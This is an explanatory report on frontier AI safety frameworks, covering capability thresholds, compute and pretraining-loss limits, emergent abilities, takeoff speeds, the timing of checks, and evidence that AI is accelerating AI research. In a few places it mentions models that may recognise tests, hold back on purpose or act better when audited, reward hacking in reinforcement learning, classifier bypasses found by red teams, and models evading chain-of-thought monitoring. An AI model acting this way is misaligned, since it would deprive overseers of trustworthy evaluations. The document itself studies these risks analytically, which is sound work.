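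When a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind's review before external release covers a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the company has also strengthened its protection against theft to what it calls security level 2+ for three types of dangerous ability.

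At all three companies, insiders make the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

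At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. Both bodies must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks other companies are already creating. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the risk report omits important information.

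ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, reports that a designated internal body at Google must approve a safety case before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the new governance section thin. It also finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

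Governments have begun to turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how it meets such laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach to cover risks throughout training and would revise the framework.

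### How common the commitments are

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies from the three companies above and from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

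METR's count shows that if-then commitments have spread well beyond the company that introduced them. But a quarter of the policies set no capability thresholds, and a third did not commit the developer to halt development under any stated conditions. A developer in that third could keep a dangerous model off the market and continue training it. METR counted what companies had written, which is weaker evidence than what they do, and it left out developers that have published nothing. For Anthropic, it used version 2.2 of the policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite that made the company's firmest promises to delay depend on competitors.

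### One model through a complete check

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The numbers in this example are invented, and real checks differ in detail.

Specialists begin with threat modeling, which means deciding what kind of attacker they are worried about and what currently stops such people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, also puts this step before the assessment of the model's abilities. Without it, developers would learn little about danger from a model's high score on a biology exam, since a lack of scientific knowledge may not be what holds attackers back.

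The first test is a large set of automated questions about planning, obtaining materials and solving laboratory problems. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. The specialists think real danger begins at a score of around 80 out of 100, and the company has set its alarm at 60, which leaves a safety buffer of about 20 points. The model scores 68.

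A score of 68 is high enough to require a closer look, though it does not show that the model is dangerous. Engineers start preparing safeguards immediately in case the company needs them. Meanwhile, researchers recruit people with basic scientific training to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills. Half of them can use the model, and the others have only ordinary reference tools. Those with the model complete 30% of the tasks, and those without it complete 20%.

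The company had decided before the trial that an improvement of 20 percentage points would be serious. The measured improvement is 10 points, but because the trial was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 25. Outside testers reach a similar result. Researchers also look for signs that the model recognized the tests or held back on purpose. They find none, but they cannot rule out either possibility.

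The company's best estimate of the model's capability is below the threshold, but the range of plausible results extends above it. Because the company can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it treats the model as though it had.

Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers that scan questions and answers. Staff monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and scientists can apply for access with fewer restrictions. The company also limits which employees and programs can reach the model's parameters, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters.

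The company then has to estimate the remaining risk, so it tests each safeguard separately and hires people to attack it. OpenAI has abandoned as flawed the method of giving the protected model the original questions again and measuring how far its score falls. A model that refuses a plain question may answer a disguised one. In the attack tests, one team finds a way past the classifiers, and engineers close the gap. A second team fails to get past them in the time it has. The final assessment records this result and the remaining risks, including undiscovered attacks, theft and slow detection of misuse.

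The company's safety group can now recommend release, more tests or narrower access, and the chief executive makes the decision. In this case, the evidence might support releasing the model through an app with the safeguards running. It would not support publishing the parameters, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals and run the model without the classifiers. Before publishing them, the company would need a new check in which testers retrain the model as an attacker might. Even after an app release, the company would have to reassess the model if somebody found a better way to draw out its abilities.

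## What should separate one stage from the next?

To check a system at each stage, a developer must be able to tell where one stage ends and the next begins. LeCun's critics doubt that comparisons with animals can mark those points. Laws mostly mark them by the computing power used in training, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether a different measure would work better.

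### Animals as a scale

In 2023 an interviewer for The Hub told Tegmark that LeCun had compared current AI to a rat's brain. Tegmark answered that GPT-4 could translate English into Chinese and turn a lullaby into a sonnet, which rats cannot do. LeCun also ranks language models below a cat, because a cat understands the physical world better. Each man is right about the ability he chose. An animal has to see, move and find food to survive, so it has those abilities together, whereas a model that learns from text acquires a very different set.

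By late 2026, AI systems' abilities were extremely uneven. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI classifies as Critical, and its models had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). LeCun still held that such systems lacked an animal's grasp of the physical world.

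This makes it hard to tie safeguards to a general level. Suppose a rule requires strict safeguards once a system reaches human level. If the weakest ability sets the level, Astra needs only the safeguards for something below a cat. If the strongest ability sets it, a chess program needs the safeguards for a superhuman machine. Averaging doesn't help much either. A model that scores 50 out of 100 on each of ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 95 at hacking and 45 at everything else, but the second would be far more useful to a criminal.

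### Training compute

Lawmakers favor training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶, as the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) explains.

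The higher threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, misses some of the strongest models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer operations than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to better algorithms. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without ever exceeding the threshold in a training run. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but companies also use it to run experiments and generate training data, which a limit on individual training runs does not cover.

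Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would cover more models, but only temporarily, because training is becoming more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ two years later. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to watch, but they need to revise it regularly even for that purpose.

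### Pachocki's common limits

Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring what a model has learned. After the first phase of training, testers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

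Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on later tasks, though *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the relationship as "far from absolute". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a huge body of data. Developers should therefore track how good their predictors are and use the result in shared safety standards.

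Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The breakthroughs in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He did not know what they would be, and thought developers might not be testing for them yet.

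*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

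A common limit is closer to LeCun's original picture than the safety frameworks are, because it would apply even if nobody had found a particular dangerous ability. This would give valuable protection against abilities nobody thought to test for, but the industry would have to guess where to put the limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (post reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

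*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four of the difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any test that a developer could use to decide what to do, it does not measure progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models find a word equally hard to predict, with a total loss of 1.2. A company that splits the word into two tokens reports 0.6 per token, and a company that splits it into three reports 0.4. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they were. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead would remove this distortion. Differences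 in training data are harder to adjust for. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data and the method of splitting text determine how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return on December 4, 2026. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures:

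| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different text and in different units. The three Claude models have nearly the same loss but differ by more than ten points in capability. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. This is a later phase of training in which a computer rewards the model for good answers or actions, and pretraining loss does not reflect the improvement.

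A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be capable of, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a model with a high loss may still be unsafe.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov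 was unsure that they do, and companies might well put more effort into later training once they could no longer improve pretraining.

Kaplan also objected that developers could easily make loss look worse than it should. They could change how training winds down, add a different training objective, or leave a mismatch between the format of the training text and the test text. These changes don't have to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a capability score look bad is harder, because the company has to sell a worse model or lie about it. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle with a company that changed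 its training objective for partly genuine reasons.

Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating when a task is badly designed. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. In its automated audits, misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 in Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 in Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 in Opus 5.5 and 2.67 in Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. He also concedes, in Pachocki's favor, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read.

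Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share many of his objections but still think a loss limit would be better than no limit. These positions are compatible, since Pachocki himself wrote of "other measurements". The evidence against relying on loss alone is strong.

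### A single capability score

The index in Kaplan's comparison, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how the method places models and tests on one scale even when no model has taken every test. In a standard version, a model of ability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results.

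The score includes gains from reinforcement learning, but a developer gets it only after training the model. It also reduces uneven abilities to one number, so it can hide a model's strong hacking skills, just as an average can.

Equal differences in score do not mean equal differences in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Developers can rank models without such a scale, but a staged plan also commits them to keeping each step small. An index cannot establish that a five-point step is as safe near the top of the scale as it was near the bottom.

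### Why thresholds for particular dangers differ

If each danger has its own thresholds, a model can be at a late stage for cyberattacks and an early stage for biological weapons, and the developer can apply different safeguards to each. This is the most defensible version of the idea that capability has ordered stages, but it replaces the single sequence with one for each danger, and it covers only dangers that someone has listed.

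Companies have not agreed on where to divide the stages or what to measure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold undecided, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

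One threshold set by Magic, a smaller coding company, is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Outsiders often cannot tell which company is stricter, because the companies rely on private tests.

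Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $5 million of damage per success, or $100 million in total. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. They also lower the figure if access to the model is restricted and may raise it if the weights are open.

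The formula requires a company to state its assumptions, which makes it better than a threshold of "meaningful" help, but its inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose their own cyber values for illustration and found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

### When the baseline moves

Any measure of added harm needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares the help a model gives with what would be available in a world without generative AI. Amazon's covers only what the model adds "beyond other publicly available research or tools", as Jackson and colleagues record, so its baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better tool.

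Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with the tools now available, and companies accept any new model that raises the chance by less than 5 percentage points. Five companies in turn release models that each add 4 points. Every release passes, and the attacker's chance reaches 30%. If companies had compared each model with the original 10% instead, the second model would have failed because it brought the total increase to 8 points.

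Companies have a serious argument for the moving baseline, which is that holding back a model prevents little harm if criminals can already download an equally capable one. OpenAI's framework allows for this reasoning under the term "marginal risk", which takes other developers' behavior into account. But each developer can use the same argument, and each release strengthens it for the next. A single careless release of an open-weight model can raise the baseline permanently. Anterola and colleagues warn of a related race to the bottom, in which weak or unverifiable thresholds at one company put pressure on the others to match them.

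Fixed baselines get harder to use as AI spreads. To measure what a model adds to the tools of 2021, researchers must find people willing to work without newer ones. Attackers and defenders have also changed since then. Still, even a rough comparison with a fixed date would show a rise that the moving baseline hides. A company could use that comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous, and consider separately whether withholding the model would still help.

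## Can capability jump past the next check?

A capability threshold protects people only if someone tests a model after it crosses the threshold and before it becomes dangerous. AI capability could outpace that test in three ways. An ability might appear suddenly, so that one model fails at a task and the next masters it. Capability might rise smoothly but too fast for developers to prepare safeguards. Or AI might speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further.

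To catch sudden jumps, developers need tests that register partial success. To cope with fast growth, they need more frequent checks, a wider safety buffer or a pause while the safeguards catch up. A feedback loop is harder to plan for, because a testing schedule that works this year may be too slow next year.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that developers can extrapolate from past models' scores to predict when a future model will become dangerous. They collected many tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did well. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it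 and smaller ones do not, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of the reported jumps in capability. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a near miss. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, its scores rose smoothly with model size.

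A formula that LeCun used to argue against language models reproduces the effect. If a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and a model's error rate is *e* per step, the model succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Suppose the task has 50 steps and each new model makes half as many errors as the last.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
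| 2 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 73% |

A tester who gives each model ten attempts will probably see the first two models fail every time. The third has a 45% chance of also failing all ten, yet the fifth succeeds more often than not. Recording each model's accuracy per step would have let the tester predict this rise in success.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that testers should measure partial progress, but their result is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. Harm can arrive abruptly even when the underlying skill improves steadily, because a criminal who needs a complete attack gains almost nothing from the second model and a great deal from the fifth.

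Later work still found some jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases it examined.

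Developers may still get some warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have it. Anthropic's first safety policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so such a forecast would reach about one check ahead.

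### What Yudkowsky, Christiano and LeCun expect

The larger argument is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expects sharp gains, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) cites human evolution as evidence. A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but humans can do far more, such as travel to the moon. *AGI Ruin* (2022) adds the example of AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game Go after about a day of playing against itself. If general intelligence improves this sharply, the next system developers build could be much more capable than the last one they checked.

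Christiano answered the evolutionary argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could leave a large improvement unused for a long time. AI companies are looking for useful abilities, so he expects slightly weaker systems to come first. To test the two views, he predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything governments have dealt with.

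LeCun also expects continuous progress, because he thinks human-level AI needs designs nobody has invented yet. But that is mainly a reason to expect the rise toward human-level AI to start late. If someone found the missing design, companies would already have enormous data centers to run it on, and capability could then rise quickly.

After a debate in 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the ability arrived much as Christiano's theory would suggest. A Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before, and a near miss like that is the sort of warning a staged plan needs.

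### How much time a check needs

Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly the developer can respond. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the developer sets its alarm at 1/*B* of the dangerous level, where *B* is the size of the safety buffer. Capability then reaches the dangerous level log₂(*B*) doublings after the alarm, which takes *d* × log₂(*B*) months.

In the worst case, the model passes the alarm level just after a check. If checks come every *t* months, the company learns of this *t* months later and then needs another *L* months to prepare safeguards. The safeguards are ready in time if

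*t* + *L* ≤ *d* × log₂(*B*).

A plan that works at one rate of growth can fail at a faster one, even if capability never jumps. Suppose a company has a fourfold buffer, checks capability every three months and takes six months to build safeguards, so it needs nine months in total. If capability doubles every six months, the buffer lasts twelve months and the plan works. If capability doubles every three months, the buffer lasts six months and the safeguards arrive three months late.

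Some measured doubling times are longer than the break-even point, which is 4.5 months in this example, and others are shorter. Researchers often track a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for cyberattack tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend. For a broader range of tasks, *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar fall in METR's estimate, from about 7 months to about 3.5.

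| Doubling time | Months from alarm to danger | Months needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 9 | In time |
| 4.7 | 9.4 | 9 | Barely in time |
| 3.5 | 7 | 9 | Two months late |

These figures illustrate how rising capability puts pressure on a schedule of checks, but they cannot show when a real danger would arise, because nobody has shown that a model becomes four times as dangerous when it can complete tasks four times as long.

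Testing more often would help the company only a little. With monthly checks and a doubling time of three months, it needs seven months, and the buffer still gives it only six. It could widen the buffer instead. The buffer would have to be 2 raised to the power (*t* + *L*)/*d*, which is about 3 if capability doubles every six months, 8 if it doubles every three months and 64 if it doubles every six weeks. A 64-fold buffer would trigger alarms for models that are nowhere near dangerous, and a company that keeps getting such alarms may stop taking them seriously.

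It works better to pause capability increases when the alarm goes off. The formula assumes capability keeps rising while engineers build the safeguards. If the developer pauses instead, only the three months between checks count, and the plan works even at the faster rate. So the faster AI improves, the more a staged plan depends on the developer's willingness to pause.

### Sudden results in cyberattack tests

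Cyberattack tests provide the best recent evidence of jumps, because testers have run successive models through the same exercises. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The step counts show a substantial improvement on something earlier models could already partly do, which looks like a new ability when testers count only finished attacks.

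AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run cut short by a technical fault. OpenAI had released Sol only in July.

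This is the sharpest change in the 2026 evidence, but part of it comes from counting only complete successes. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested both models on smaller challenges. From Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "elite". These are large gains for one generation of models, but Sol could already solve some of the challenges. AISI also acknowledged that Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

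The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Sol faced the same range and failed, so these conditions do not explain the difference between the models. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That could be a new ability, or an old one that became reliable enough to use.

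A check before release can still work when capability jumps between two models, and OpenAI's early tests did flag Astra in August. But a plan that uses the previous model's scores to estimate how much time is left will fail. A jump also leaves testers short of tests that are hard enough. According to Thesis9, Zero Energy took five months to build and AISI had meant it to stay difficult for some time, but the first Astra model to try it succeeded. If a developer has to build a new test before each check, the timing calculation should include the months that takes.

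Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked for a jump across a wider set of results. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measured whether a model could exploit a known software flaw. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and the surge in discoveries coincided with a surge in spending. On curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

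Epoch AI's analysis supports a moderate jump in one skill. In the timing example with a six-month doubling time, a jump worth seven months would leave the company five of its twelve months, but it needs nine. Epoch AI also found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was much stronger. A developer that had tested only the early version would have missed most of the jump.

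Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the jump was roughly on trend given the model's greater size, although being able to increase size again was a break with the recent past. If he is right, the jump was easier to prepare for than an unexplained one, because a company knows when it is about to train a much larger model and can schedule extra checks.

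### The break in OpenAI's loss record

The pretraining losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 also show an abrupt change, this time in the speed of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The difference matters for Pachocki's proposed limits. At the old rate, OpenAI would need more than two and a half years to get from 0.76, where the breakthroughs in mathematics began, to 0.70, where he expected further transformative abilities. At the new rate, it would need less than five months, too little time for the safeguards in the timing example.

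There are good reasons not to extend the steep line very far. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. This would be the kind of overhang Christiano warned about, and OpenAI could not repeat it until new improvements had built up. gw called this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the record well, since Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

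General measures of capability show no matching break. On December 5, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long written answer and that loss does not capture this, which might explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarizes the hypothesis. Until someone tests it, the loss record is good evidence that one ingredient of progress sped up at one company, and weaker evidence that capability as a whole did.

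It is also unclear from the record whether AI caused the change. Catching up on delayed work would produce a burst of progress without any feedback loop. OpenAI thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. A second burst so soon after the first would be harder to explain as catching up on delayed work.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

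METR looked for a feedback loop more directly, spending eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

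METR's estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

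METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and found no bottleneck holding progress back (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This seems to conflict with forecasts that tie progress closely to computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, concluded that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, but they assumed in their model that software alone could not drive an explosion. METR's result does not refute theirs, because companies use compute for experiments as well as training.

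The doubling may instead reflect a change in training that Anthropic benefited from later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist pointed out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so each company doubled its pace once. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR itself thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted METR's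 data well.

METR's work is fairly strong evidence that capability has been growing faster, but only suggestive evidence of a feedback loop. AI can speed up research without starting a loop. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the research goes twice as fast, but further improvements in AI coding can't speed it up any more. A loop needs AI to keep taking over more parts of the work. According to the Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

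Developers should act before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

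A loop would shorten the time a buffer provides, even if it started slowly. Suppose capability first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. A fourfold buffer covers two doublings. The first two take 10.8 months, so the company's nine-month plan works. If the alarm goes off one doubling later, the two doublings after it take about 8.6 months, and the plan fails. If research instead became harder as quickly as AI became more helpful, each doubling would still take six months and the plan would keep working.

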